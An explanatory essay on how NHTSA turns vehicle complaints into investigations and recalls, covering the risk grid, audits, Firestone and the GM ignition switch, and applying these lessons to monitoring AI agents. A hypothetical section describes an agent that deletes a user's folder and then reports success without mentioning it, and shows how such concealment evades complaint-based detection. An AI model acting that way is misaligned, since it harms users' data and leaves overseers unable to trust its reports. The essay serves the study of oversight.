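# From user complaints to recalls: what vehicle defect investigations teach about detecting misbehaving AI agents

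## How a driver's complaint can lead to a recall

In the United States, the Office of Defects Investigation, part of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, decides whether thousands of separate complaints about cars describe the same defect. The office's staff review about 80,000 complaints a year, according to NHTSA's *FY 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025). They open formal investigations into a few dozen of the patterns they find, and they press manufacturers into recalls. In a recall, the manufacturer must notify owners of the safety defect and fix it for free.

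Companies that sell AI agents now face a version of the same problem. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as editing files or sending messages, rather than only producing text. It misbehaves when, once deployed, it takes an action that its user or operator did not want or had forbidden, whatever the cause. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to repair one file and find that it has deleted the folder. The developer will have tested the agent before release, but only on tasks its staff thought of. Users then run it on their own files and accounts, with instructions nobody tried in advance. The company's records may show only a valid delete command, but the programmer knows that something went wrong, so the first sign of trouble may be a complaint.

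Regulators have far more experience with cars than with AI agents. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. NHTSA publishes complaints, investigation files and recall reports, so outsiders can follow a case from start to finish.

### What counts as a safety defect

NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for owners, quotes the statute's definitions of a defect and of motor vehicle safety. A defect includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. Because that definition is nearly circular, the definition of motor vehicle safety matters more. It requires a vehicle to perform in a way that protects people from an "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from its design, construction or performance, and from an unreasonable risk of death or injury if an accident happens. A safety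 defect is therefore a flaw that creates such a risk and that may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture.

Steering parts that suddenly break and accelerators that stick count as safety defects, but bad paint, a broken radio and heavy oil consumption do not, however many owners complain about them. There is no numerical threshold for an unreasonable risk, so the defects office has to argue each case individually.

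### From the complaint to the investigation

Some owners of the 2009 and 2010 Mazda 6 complained that the front subframe, the metal structure that carries the steering and suspension, had rusted. They said the corrosion had caused a steering mounting bolt or a suspension attachment to fail, and that the car had become hard to control. The US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, which audits NHTSA, lists the case in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023).

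An owner with a problem like this fills in a form called a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire, online or by telephone, and describes what happened in their own words. The vehicle identification number, photographs and repair bills help. The form does not require a name, but an investigator cannot call back without one. The person complaining does not have to own the car. NHTSA removes personal details and posts the complaint on its website.

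NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) gives the fullest public account of what happens next. The defects office has five investigative divisions, and each complaint about a particular model goes to the division responsible for that manufacturer. (Until a reorganisation that began in 2016, the divisions specialised in vehicle systems.) Division staff read new complaints every day. They first discard those that don't concern vehicle safety, such as complaints about seat upholstery or a road surface, and then group the ones that seem related.

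In this stage, the data review, the office examines more than complaints. Manufacturers must send early warning reports, which contain claims of death and injury, field reports from dealers and staff, and totals of complaints and warranty claims. In 2019 the office received more than 125,000 field reports and service bulletins. For cars with driving automation, it also has the crash reports that companies must file under its crash-reporting order. Statisticians look for outliers in the manufacturers' data, while investigators search crash databases, insurance records, vehicle auction sites and news stories. Investigators also check how similar models behave and how the office handled similar faults before. NHTSA is more wary of anonymous online posts because nobody can verify them.

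An investigator next scores the suspected defect for severity and frequency on a risk grid, and may take it to a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting of the office's leaders. The director decides whether to investigate. There is no set number of complaints required, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

The first formal stage is the preliminary evaluation. Investigators publish a short statement of the issue and send the manufacturer an information request, a letter asking for technical documents and its records of complaints, crashes, injuries, warranty claims, design changes and part sales. Until the manufacturer replies, the office has the complaints that owners sent to it directly and coded totals for much of the other information. Most people with a broken car probably go to a dealer instead, and the manufacturer holds those records.

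The Mazda case ended at the preliminary evaluation, which the office closed after Mazda recalled the cars. Other preliminary evaluations end without a recall. The office dropped one on electrical faults in Freightliner trucks after finding a single report since 2010 and no crashes or injuries. It dropped another, on seat belts that stayed slack in some Jeep and Dodge vehicles, because occupants could notice the fault, failures were declining and nobody had reported an injury from it.

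If the evidence suggests a defect but is incomplete, the office moves to an engineering analysis, the second and deeper stage. It opened one on Ram 2500 and 3500 pickups whose steering linkage could separate and leave the driver unable to steer. At this stage, investigators can have parts and vehicles tested at NHTSA's research centre in Ohio, survey owners, and send further letters, including some to rival manufacturers to get figures for comparison. If they conclude that a safety defect exists and the manufacturer still has not acted, a panel of experts from across the agency can review the file. If the panel agrees, the office sends a recall request letter.

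These investigations take a long time. The Inspector General's auditors sampled 27 from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed their time targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days against a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days against a target of 365. In a smaller sample from 2021, preliminary evaluations averaged 296 days, though half of the investigations in that sample were still open. NHTSA now aims to complete preliminary evaluations in eight months and engineering analyses in 18 months.

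A manufacturer starts a recall by filing a defect report with NHTSA. It must file within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect. The report must describe the defect, the vehicles affected, the risk, how the manufacturer found the problem and what it will do about it. The manufacturer then has 60 days to notify owners. Owners do not have to respond, and the average completion rate for vehicle recalls issued in 2024 was 73.4 percent, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026).

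### Why so few cases end in an order

NHTSA can formally decide that a defect exists and order a recall, but it seldom needs to. When a defect investigation finds a problem, the manufacturer ordinarily recalls the vehicles at the agency's urging, during or after the investigation. NHTSA classifies this as an "influenced recall".

Both sides have reasons to settle. A manufacturer can challenge a recall order in a federal district court, where NHTSA's evidence that the defect exists and affects safety must outweigh the manufacturer's evidence to the contrary. By settling, the agency saves time and avoids the risk of losing. The manufacturer may otherwise have to write to its customers while the case is still running and tell them that the government considers their cars defective. It must also report a defect whether or not anyone orders a recall, and it can face civil penalties for delay.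 By the time it receives a recall request letter, it has seen where the evidence points and had a chance to respond. But a recall agreed in this way leaves no ruling on whether the defect existed, so the next investigator has less to cite.

Before any investigation opens, NHTSA meets regularly with manufacturers to review data and possible safety issues. It says these talks are why recalls rose in the years before 2020 while formal investigations declined. But the auditors found a case in which the office declined to open an investigation because it expected the manufacturer to act soon. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember discussing the issue.

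### The numbers, in 2019 and now

In 2019, NHTSA received 75,267 complaints, of which 32,482 (43 percent) needed further substantive review. It counted 88 formal investigations and oversaw 966 recalls, which covered 38.6 million vehicles and 14.4 million pieces of equipment.

The Inspector General's audit reported that NHTSA opened 88 investigations in 2019, but NHTSA itself reported opening 37 that year while continuing work on others already pending. The figure of 88 very probably includes both new and pending investigations.

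Most recalls begin inside the company, when its own tests, inspections or warranty records reveal a fault that it must then report, so the 966 recalls are not simply a filtered subset of the 75,267 complaints. Some recalls cover vehicles or equipment that violate a specific federal safety standard, which is grounds for recall even without a finding of a defect. NHTSA's annual report counts slightly fewer recalls for 2019, 963, and attributes 151 to such noncompliance and 812 to defects. NHTSA influenced only 57 of the 963.

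The newest figures look much the same. The four quarters from April 2025 to March 2026 in NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* total 76,304 complaints, 38 new investigations and 1,008 recalls. But the workforce is smaller, with NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* putting the whole agency, not just the defects office, at 782 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025 and 590 in fiscal 2026.

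The size of the recalls that NHTSA influences suggests that its investigations matter. In calendar 2025 the agency influenced 123 of 997 recalls, the highest number since 2014, and those 123 covered 15.8 million of the 31.3 million vehicles and other items recalled. Influenced recalls averaged about 128,000 items, compared with about 18,000 for the others. Companies may recall small batches readily but hold back when a recall would be expensive, or widespread faults may attract investigations because they produce more complaints. The totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right. They may also understate the agency's effect, because NHTSA's definition of an influenced recall excludes those that follow an informal meeting without an investigation.

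### Reading a count of complaints

NHTSA's technical staff compare the number of complaints with how many vehicles were built and how long those vehicles have been on the road. A hypothetical example shows why this comparison is needed and what can still go wrong.

Suppose owners of model A have filed 80 complaints about steering, and owners of model B only 12. There are 200,000 of model A, all on the road for four years, and 20,000 of model B, on the road for one. The exposure, meaning the amount of use from which reports could have come, is 800,000 vehicle-years for A and 20,000 for B. (For other products the unit might be miles, users or agent tasks.) Model A therefore has 10 complaints per 100,000 vehicle-years and model B has 60, a rate six times as high despite fewer complaints.

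Most people whose steering fails never write to the government, which is under-reporting. If one affected owner in ten does so, the 12 complaints about model B stand for 120 failures. Under-reporting would do little harm to comparisons if it were the same everywhere, but it need not be. Let one in 50 owners of model A report, perhaps because the cars are older and their owners expect trouble. Its 80 complaints then stand for 4,000 failures, or 500 per 100,000 vehicle-years, against 600 for model B, and the sixfold gap has nearly vanished. In general

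complaints = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported

and someone who knows only the complaints and the exposure can work out the product of the last two terms but neither of them separately.

The share of failures that owners report can also change suddenly. Model B's 120 failures a year, or ten a month, normally produce one complaint a month. After a television report about its steering, half of the affected owners complain, and the monthly count rises from one to five although the cars fail as often as before. This is called a publicity effect, which is a rise in complaints caused by news coverage or a recall without any rise in failures.

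Even when reporting is steady and exposure is known, complaint counts vary by chance. Suppose that sound cars normally draw 10 complaints per 100,000 vehicle-years, so that a sound model with 20,000 cars averages two a year, and that the office investigates any model of that size with five or more in a year. If complaints arrive independently, the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, predicts that a sound model will reach five in about 5 percent of years. Among 1,000 such models, there would be about 53 false alarms a year (investigations where there is no defect), more than all the investigations the real office opened in the year to March 2026. The office would also miss a model with a defect that triples its complaints, to an average of six a year, in the roughly 29 percent of years when it drew fewer than five.

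Raising the threshold to eight complaints cuts false alarms to about one a year, but the office would then miss the defective model in 74 percent of years. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) describe the same dilemma in practice for a regulator short of staff. Opening a case too early wastes effort or pushes a manufacturer into a premature recall, while waiting leaves people using a possibly unsafe product for longer. More complaints would make the choice easier, but in this example they come only from more cars on the road or more time.

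## The risk grid that decides which complaints are investigated

The defects office acts on fewer complaints when a fault could injure people badly or give them no warning than when the danger is small or obvious. To do this consistently, investigators rank each suspected defect on a risk grid by severity, detectability and frequency. According to the National Law Review, the Inspector General's auditors found in 2015 that staff who screened complaints had no agreed guidance on how to weigh the complaint rate, the severity and the likely cause.

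### Severity and warning

The office has separate grids for particular hazards, such as loss of steering, and for particular components, such as brakes. In its 2020 account of the process, NHTSA printed a generic one as an example:

| Severity level | Would a typical driver notice the fault? | Injury if it fails | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 4 | Frequency 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
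| SL-5 | No, or hardly | Severe or fatal | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| SL-4 | No, or hardly | Moderate | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| SL-3 | Yes | Severe or fatal | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| SL-2 | Yes | Moderate | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
| SL-1 | Not considered | Minor | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

The colours show how much a fault needs attention, from green (least) to red (most). Although NHTSA does not put it this way, the colour depends on the sum of the severity and frequency levels. A total of five or less is green, six is yellow, and seven or more is red. A fault that causes only minor injuries can therefore never be red, however common it is.

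Investigators grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard medical scale on which 1 is the mildest. Severe injuries score 3 or above, including death, and usually involve a hospital stay or major treatment. Moderate injuries score 2. Minor injuries score 1, and any allegation of an injury such as a small cut also counts as minor.

Detectability is whether a typical driver or occupant could reasonably be expected to notice something wrong. Warning lights, messages, odd noises and changes in handling all count as signs. For the same injury, a fault that drivers cannot notice ranks two levels above one they can, while going from moderate to severe injury raises the rank by only one level. SL-4, a hidden fault that causes moderate injury, therefore ranks above SL-3, a noticeable fault that can kill.

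For example, a wheel bearing might grind loudly for weeks before it fails and could then cause a fatal crash, while a seat frame might crack silently and could break someone's ankle. At frequency level 3, the bearing is yellow and the seat frame is red. Ranking the seat frame higher makes sense if most drivers who hear the grinding take the car to a garage, because then few of the faulty bearings hurt anyone. It makes less sense if drivers ignore the noise or can't afford the repair, and a pedestrian in the car's path gets no warning. NHTSA gives no figures to justify a difference of two levels, so it looks like a judgement by experienced engineers.

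### Which complaints count together

The frequency level comes from what NHTSA calls a normalised rate, based on the number of incidents in a defined period. Manufacturers report how many vehicles of each model and year they have built, and the office can use that count as the denominator.

Investigators also have to decide which incidents to count together. NHTSA requires the incidents to appear to have a common fault condition, meaning that the same or a similar part failed in a similar way under similar circumstances, and a common fault consequence, meaning that similar failures had similar effects. An apparent match is enough because nobody has confirmed the cause at this stage.

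A recent case shows why the distinction between condition and consequence matters. On 13 November 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of Honda and Acura vehicles from the 2024 to 2026 model years. Their engines switch off at a stop to save fuel and, according to 701 complaints, sometimes fail to start again. The office already had an investigation open into the same symptom, covering all of these vehicles except the 2026 models. According to NHTSA's opening document for that investigation, many complainants said their cars still failed to restart after Honda's repairs. Despite the shared consequence, the office kept the two cases separate because the vehicles in the new one seemed to have different root causes and responded differently to repairs.

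The new investigation covers 1,033,632 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe into 1 Million Hondas Over Auto Stop-Start Failures* (2026). That is about 68 complaints per 100,000 vehicles. The rate is crude because some of these cars have been on the road for years and others for weeks, and because the earlier investigation may have prompted some owners to complain.

The severity is harder to judge. Potter points out in *Over 1 Million Honda And Acura Vehicles Face Start/Stop Failure* that NHTSA's summary lists no crashes, fires, injuries or deaths. Drivers can often restart the engine by shifting to Park and pressing the start button, but a car that fails to restart at a green light could be hit from behind. If investigators expect severe injuries and think drivers would notice the fault, it belongs in SL-3 and turns red at frequency level 4. If drivers get no useful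 warning before the engine fails to restart, it belongs in SL-5 and turns red at level 2.

A week earlier the office had opened a preliminary evaluation of 2021 to 2026 Ford Explorers with far less evidence: eight complaints and four manufacturers' reports of death or injury, all alleging burns from a seat-mounted side airbag. Doctors had typically diagnosed second- or third-degree burns. The burns come without warning, so the fault probably belongs in SL-4 or SL-5, where a low frequency is enough to justify an investigation. *Before the Recall*, a guide for car companies by the law firm Honigman, describes the same trade-off. It says that no set number of incidents makes a defect, and that severe faults need fewer. The airbag fault can appear only in Explorers whose side airbags have gone off, so dividing by every Explorer on the road would make it look rarer than it is.

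### What outsiders cannot check

NHTSA's account does not give the rates that separate the frequency levels, the length of the "defined period", or whether the rate is per vehicle or per vehicle-year. It also omits the grids for particular hazards and parts, which investigators would use for a steering or brake fault. The opening documents for the Honda and Ford cases describe the complaints but give no grid score. An outsider can calculate 68 complaints per 100,000 Hondas but can't tell whether that is level 2 or level 4.

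The 2020 grid may also be out of date. NHTSA told the Inspector General in 2023 that it had revised its risk grids based on experience.

### The audit of May 2023

A grid can make decisions consistent only if investigators fill it in and act on the result. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, an audit by the Inspector General, tested whether they did. The auditors drew 27 cases at random from 69 that the office had opened in 2018 and 2019, and hand-picked eight of the 31 from 2021. They skipped 2020 because the office introduced new procedures that year.

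Nearly all of these cases had missed their time targets, which staff blamed on the large volume of correspondence, slow approvals and extensions for manufacturers. They also said that leaders needed time to word refusals tactfully when members of the public had petitioned for an investigation. The office should have answered one petitioner within 120 days but took 695 days to refuse the request.

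The auditors also looked at 182 issues that were under review in September 2021 but had not become investigations. Each should have had an issue prioritisation score, which is separate from the grid score and ranks the issue against the office's other active issues. The score was missing for 74 of them (41 percent), including some that alleged fires, fuel leaks and child seats detaching from their bases. One division was missing 16 percent of its scores and another was missing 61 percent. Of 30 cases that had become investigations, 13 had no grid score in the database.

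The auditors then selected the two issues with the highest priority scores in each of the five divisions, ten of the 182 in all. More than eight months later, the office was still reviewing five of the ten and had not opened an investigation into any of them, although three of those five were red. Staff had validated the grid score of only one of the ten. The issues were 771 days old on average.

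None of this broke a rule about red scores, because no rule required the office to investigate them. The office defines a red score as meaning that an issue requires investigative action, but its procedure only told investigators to refer a red issue to their division chief, who would take it to the weekly "Hot Issues" meeting. An issue could also get there without a red score if it was of "high interest", a term the office had not defined. Officials said it might mean media attention or a connection with driver assistance systems.

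NHTSA replied that the auditors had mainly found incomplete documentation and missed internal deadlines, which did not show that its safety work was inadequate. It often gets manufacturers to act before an investigation ends, and it keeps some cases open on purpose to supervise a repair. That is a fair answer on the deadlines but a weaker one on the missing scores, because without a score neither the office's managers nor an auditor can tell whether an investigator judged a fuel leak to be minor or never assessed it. The auditors also described a recall that was late because the office first gave the manufacturer three months to repair more cars under a technical bulletin to dealers.

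The auditors made 12 recommendations, several of them directly about the grid. They said the office should set out when to open an investigation, make the grid and the escalation procedure consistent, decide which issues go to the weekly meeting, and define "high interest". Other recommendations covered realistic deadlines, records of talks with manufacturers, and merging the office's scattered databases. NHTSA accepted ten, partly accepted one, and rejected one that called for a consistent procedure for negotiating with manufacturers. It said such a procedure could reduce its flexibility, but agreed to record the outcomes. It asked the auditors to close seven recommendations immediately, including the one on when to open an investigation, and promised to finish another four by the end of July 2023. NHTSA did not explain the new rule on opening investigations in its reply.

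DOT OIG (2023), the Inspector General's office, listed all 12 recommendations as "resolved but open". "Resolved" means only that the auditors and the agency agree on what to do. A recommendation closes once the agency has supplied evidence that it did it, according to DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The whole department had 628 open recommendations at the end of March 2026, but the report does not list them individually, so it is unclear how many of the 12 are among them. The auditors issued no new audit of NHTSA in the six months the report covers. NHTSA had been slow to keep earlier promises. The Inspector General made ten recommendations to it in 2011, and the title of a follow-up, DOT OIG's *Additional Efforts Are Needed To Ensure NHTSA’s Full Implementation*, shows that the agency had not finished carrying them out.

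Outsiders can see that NHTSA has relaxed its time targets and that the mix of investigations has shifted. Judging by the case numbers, the office had opened nine preliminary evaluations and seven engineering analyses in 2026 by 13 November. Between 2018 and 2021, it averaged 17 preliminary evaluations and four engineering analyses a year. Stricter use of the grid could explain this shift, but so could a smaller staff or more recalls agreed informally.

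### Two hypothetical agents on the grid

Suppose two AI coding agents sometimes delete the wrong folder. Agent A names the deleted folder in its closing message. Agent B reports that the task succeeded and does not mention the folder. The figures below are invented.

To use the grid, someone has to decide how severe the loss of a folder is. Suppose it counts as a moderate injury. Agent A then belongs in SL-2, because its users know what happened, and agent B belongs in SL-4, because its users don't. Agent A would turn red only at frequency level 5, and agent B at level 3. That seems right, because someone using agent A can stop it and restore the folder from a backup the same evening, while someone using agent B may carry on for weeks, until the backup has expired.

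The comparison with cars is a little loose, though, because a driver can hear a grinding bearing before anyone gets hurt, whereas agent A's message arrives after the folder is deleted. The message helps only if the user can still undo the deletion. For users without a backup, both agents arguably belong in SL-4.

Suppose each agent carries out a million tasks a month and wrongly deletes a folder in 100 of them. All of agent A's affected users notice, and one in five complains, which makes 20 complaints. Only a quarter of agent B's affected users notice, and one in five of those complains, which makes five. If frequency level 2 starts at three complaints per million tasks, level 3 at 10, level 4 at 30 and level 5 at 100, agent A is at level 3, in the green area of the grid, and agent B is at level 2, in the yellow area.

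So far the grid still puts the agents in a sensible order. But if only one in 50 affected users noticed a missing folder, agent B would draw roughly one complaint every two and a half months. It would fall to level 1 and turn green, while deleting as many folders as before. Concealment raises the severity level by at most two, but it can cut the number of complaints by any amount. Hidden faults in cars pose the same problem, but a crack in a steering part tends to end in a failure that the driver cannot miss. A programmer may never look for the missing folder, or may assume that they deleted it themselves. For agent B, a regulator would need to estimate frequency from agent logs as well as complaints.

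**Harm.** Read literally, the published grid has no place for either agent, because even its lowest row requires someone to allege an injury. The defects office seems to consider more than injuries in practice, since the auditors listed property damage among the possible consequences of a red issue. But the published grid gives no way to compare a burnt garage with a broken leg, let alone with a lost folder. A scale for agents could consider whether the damage can be repaired, how much time and money the repair would take, and how many people are affected. It would still have to allow for wide variation, because the same deletion might lose one user ten minutes of work and another a year of research. An agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong person does a different kind of harm, which no backup can reverse.

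**Exposure.** NHTSA knows how many Hondas there are because manufacturers must report their production. An outsider usually doesn't know how many tasks an agent has carried out, and the total may be the wrong denominator anyway. If only 100,000 of agent A's million tasks involved changing files, its 20 complaints come to 200 per million relevant tasks. That is level 5, which moves agent A from green to red with the same number of deletions. The Explorer airbag case raised the same problem, but it is harder to solve for agents because investigators can at least agree on what an airbag deployment is. Before anyone could set cut-offs for agents, they would have to settle what counts as a task and which tasks gave the agent a chance to do the harm.

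To count 20 deletions together, investigators would need a common fault condition. The underlying AI model is too broad a grouping to point to a cause, because every other kind of misbehaviour by the agent involves the same model. One deletion may come from a misread folder name, another from a badly designed clean-up tool, and a third from a user's instruction that the agent took too literally. The company may also replace the model halfway through the count. Grouping by consequence, such as "deleted files outside the task", is easier and would be enough for a first look.

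The Honda investigators had a similar difficulty, since one symptom apparently had more than one cause. Their two cases differed partly in how the cars responded to repairs. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be to rerun the failed tasks, changing one thing at a time, such as the model version, the tool or the wording of the instructions, to see which change stops the deletions. Investigators would need the agent logs and a copy of the files from before the agent started work. They would also have to repeat each run many times, because an agent may act differently when given the same task twice.

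## General Motors' ignition switch: complaints that were not connected

The Honda complaints described one symptom that apparently had several causes. In General Motors (GM) small cars of the 2000s, by contrast, a single faulty part made some cars stall and kept the airbags in others from deploying in a crash. Owners reported both problems to the defects office for more than ten years, but the office never connected them. By then it also had early warning reports from manufacturers, which Congress had required after the office missed a pattern in Firestone tyre failures.

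### The insurance analyst and the Firestone tyres

Samuel Boyden worked at the head office of State Farm, which insured one in five American cars. Local claims staff who saw something odd could ring his office to ask whether a recall already covered it. In June 1998 one of them rang about a Firestone ATX tyre whose tread had peeled off, and in July three more did. Boyden searched older records and found 21 such reports, including two deaths. Fourteen of the 21 involved Ford Explorers. He e-mailed NHTSA on 22 July 1998 and, according to his testimony in hearings published by the House Committee on Commerce (2001), got no particular response. He phoned NHTSA about the tyres in 1999, first with 10 more cases and then, in December, with about 35. NHTSA had no record of those calls.

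An NHTSA employee had read the e-mail and decided it needed no further review. Sue Bailey, the agency's administrator, defended the decision at the hearing, saying that Firestone had made about 47 million of the tyres by the end of 1999, that all kinds of tyres sometimes fail, and that the agency had received only 46 reports of its own in nine years. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, replied that the office often opened investigations on as few as two complaints. He called 21 claims "almost astronomical" for a fault that people seldom report, since most drivers just replace a failed tyre.

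Ditlow had the better argument. Bailey divided the number of cases by the number of tyres on all kinds of vehicle, although two-thirds of Boyden's cases involved one model. Boyden's count also covered only the cases that one insurer's staff had thought strange enough to mention, so a low count was weak evidence that the fault was rare.

Firestone had much better evidence, with 772 claims in 1999 alone, but no rule required it to pass them on. State Farm hadn't warned Firestone of a trend either. Its spokesman told reporters that the insurer had only sought reimbursement for its policyholders (Insurance Journal, 2000). Ford began replacing the tyres on Explorers in the Gulf states in September 1999, but had no duty to tell NHTSA because the cars were abroad.

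On 7 February 2000 KHOU, a Houston television station, broadcast a report on Firestone tyres. NHTSA had 90 complaints by 2 May, when it opened a preliminary evaluation, and more than 300 by 9 August, when Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tyres. By the end of August it had 1,400, with reports of 88 deaths. Publicity caused much of this increase, since the tyres can hardly have begun failing 30 times as often within months. But NHTSA verified that many of the early reports described real crashes, so the publicity corrected an undercount.

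### Early warning reports

Congress responded with the *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act*, which became law in November 2000. The Act required NHTSA to make manufacturers report claims of death and serious injury, totals for property damage, and their repair campaigns. It also let NHTSA demand other data, and the agency chose to require complaints, warranty claims and field reports. Manufacturers now had five working days to report a foreign recall of a vehicle or part substantially similar to one sold in the United States. The maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations rose to $15 million, from a limit Ditlow had put at $925,000. Anyone who lied to regulators about a defect that had killed or seriously injured someone could face up to 15 years in prison.

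Congress asked only for a study of whether collecting insurers' claims data would be useful, so warnings like Boyden's remained voluntary. Congress also required NHTSA to specify how it would review and use the new reports. The first reporting quarter began on 1 April 2003, according to Automotive Fleet.

### A key that turned too easily

In May 2003 an owner told NHTSA that a 2003 Saturn Ion had stalled on a highway and that its steering column had locked. The Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related GM models had an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knee against the key ring, a heavy bunch of keys or a bump in the road could move it from "run" to "accessory", the position that powers the radio while the engine is off. The engine then stopped, the steering and brakes lost power assistance, and the airbags could not inflate.

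*2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), a GM slide released by the U.S. House of Representatives, described cars that left the road or hit something small shortly before a bigger impact. The first jolt may have turned the key and cut power to the airbags before the car hit a tree. Drivers whose cars only stalled would complain about the engine, while those who crashed would complain about the airbags, perhaps without knowing that the engine had stopped first.

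The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), an audit the Transportation Secretary requested after the recall, includes many of the complaints in a detailed timeline. In September 2003 an Ion driver wrote that the engine had cut out three times when a knee touched the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM. A service manager had reproduced the fault by knocking her key ring with his knee. "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one," she wrote. That November another owner reported that a dealer had taken a key off the ring and told him to watch his knee position while driving.

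Other complaints had much less detail. One from June 2005 reported that a crash had destroyed a Cobalt and injured someone, and that the airbags had not deployed. It did not include what the car had hit or whether it had left the road.

### Five labels for one fault

NHTSA's contractors assigned a component code to each complaint, and manufacturers did the same for their early warning reports. The auditors traced how five documents about the switch ended up under different headings:

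| Year | What the defects office received | Who coded it | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Complaint that a knee against the keys switched off an Ion | NHTSA's contractors | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
| 2005 | GM employee's report that a knee against the key holder stalled a Cobalt | GM | Engine and engine cooling |
| 2007 | Bulletin to dealers about keys turning by accident | GM | Steering |
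| 2007 | GM employee's report that a knee against the key ring switched off a Pontiac Solstice | GM | Electrical |
| 2007 | Death report with police evidence about the switch and airbags | GM | None of the listed systems |

Some of these choices are reasonable on their own. To a driver, a stall is an engine problem, and manufacturers had only 24 codes for vehicles with more than 15,000 parts. The office's practice was not to advise manufacturers when they asked which code to use. Owners had to choose from 18 parts on the complaint form, and the first employee to read each complaint estimated that 50 to 75 percent of complaints named the wrong part.

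Other wording seems to have been chosen to make problems sound less serious. GM kept "stall" out of its bulletin because the "hot" word might suggest a more serious safety problem, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Defects office staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid the word "fire".

Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, connected the complaints to an airbag failure while investigating a 2006 Cobalt crash that had killed two teenagers. He found that the ignition was in the accessory position and the airbags had not deployed. He searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints of Cobalts switching off on the road, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. He also found GM's bulletin. In a February 2007 report, the state patrol concluded that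 the key had probably turned and kept the airbags from deploying.

### The proposals of 2007 and 2010

GM sent the trooper's report to the defects office in June 2007. Two employees reviewed the file, and neither noted the trooper's explanation. One, an airbag investigator, noticed that the car's data recorder showed the ignition in the accessory position, but he blamed the long delay between the first and final impacts. In April 2007, a crash investigation that NHTSA had commissioned also named the switch as a possible cause. The office told the auditors that its staff had not reviewed that report.

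In September 2007 a screener (an employee who looks for patterns in complaints) proposed investigating airbags that failed to deploy in Cobalts and Ions. He cited 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths but did not mention the switch. A panel of the office's managers and staff rejected the proposal in November without recording a reason. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had thought the airbags didn't deploy because the drivers weren't wearing seatbelts and the cars had left the road. The panel took leaving the road as evidence that there was no fault, though it was probably part of how the fault caused harm.

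The airbag investigator also argued that the two models drew airbag complaints at about the same rate as similar cars. This was weaker evidence than it seems, because airbags are designed not to inflate in many crashes, and every model draws complaints from people who expected them to. A real defect can add to those complaints without making the total look unusual. The comparison also left out the stalls, which owners had reported as a separate problem.

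NHTSA's head of enforcement, who had not attended the meeting, wrote that the fatal crashes made this a proposal "we want to jump on". The office assigned the screener to monitor the issue. When the screener left NHTSA in 2008, his division chief did not reassign the job.

In 2010 new complaints led another screener to reconsider the proposal. The airbag investigator updated his figures and found the complaint rate was falling, and the screener dropped the proposal before it reached the panel. That February two employees also read a new investigation of a fatal Cobalt crash in which the ignition was in the accessory position. One did not report the findings because screening was not his job. The other did not remember the report, but said he would have noted only problems with engines, power trains and speed control, which were his area.

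The early warning reports gave the office another chance to investigate in 2011, but it still did not. Among 22 models with possible airbag problems, the Cobalt ranked only 15th for owner complaints, but fourth for reported deaths and second for injuries. Congress had wanted manufacturers' claims to reveal this kind of danger, which complaint counts missed.

GM eventually listed the two symptoms together on another slide. That slide, released as the U.S. House of Representatives' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), lists 23 allegations of airbags failing to deploy beside 26 complaints to NHTSA about the ignition turning off while driving.

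### The recall and the toll

GM told NHTSA on 7 February 2014 that it would recall certain Cobalts and Pontiac G5s. It added the Ion and other models later that month, and more model years in March. *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall* (Canis, Peterman and Pettit, 2014) put the total at 2.2 million vehicles at the end of March. *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says* (Lowy and Krishner, 2014) put it at 2.6 million in September. In June 2015 the Inspector General counted 8.7 million vehicles recalled in the United States since February 2014, probably including later recalls of other GM models whose keys could slip in the same way.

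The count of deaths rose too. In March 2014 the Lincoln Daily News reported at least 12 deaths since 2005. By 12 June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims and 229 injury claims. These approvals were decisions to pay, and the fund may not have required the same proof as a crash investigator would.

### What the auditors found in 2015

From January 2003 until the recall, the defects office received 9,266 complaints on all subjects about the cars that GM first recalled. Of these, 72 mentioned an injury and three mentioned a death. GM had also sent the office about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 reports of death or injury.

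One employee read every new complaint about every make of vehicle. In 2014 he read nearly 78,000, or about 330 per working day, while spending roughly half his time on other duties. Four hours a day for complaints would have given him about 44 seconds for each. He forwarded about 10 percent to eight screeners who were more specialised and set aside the rest, with no assurance that anyone would look at them again.

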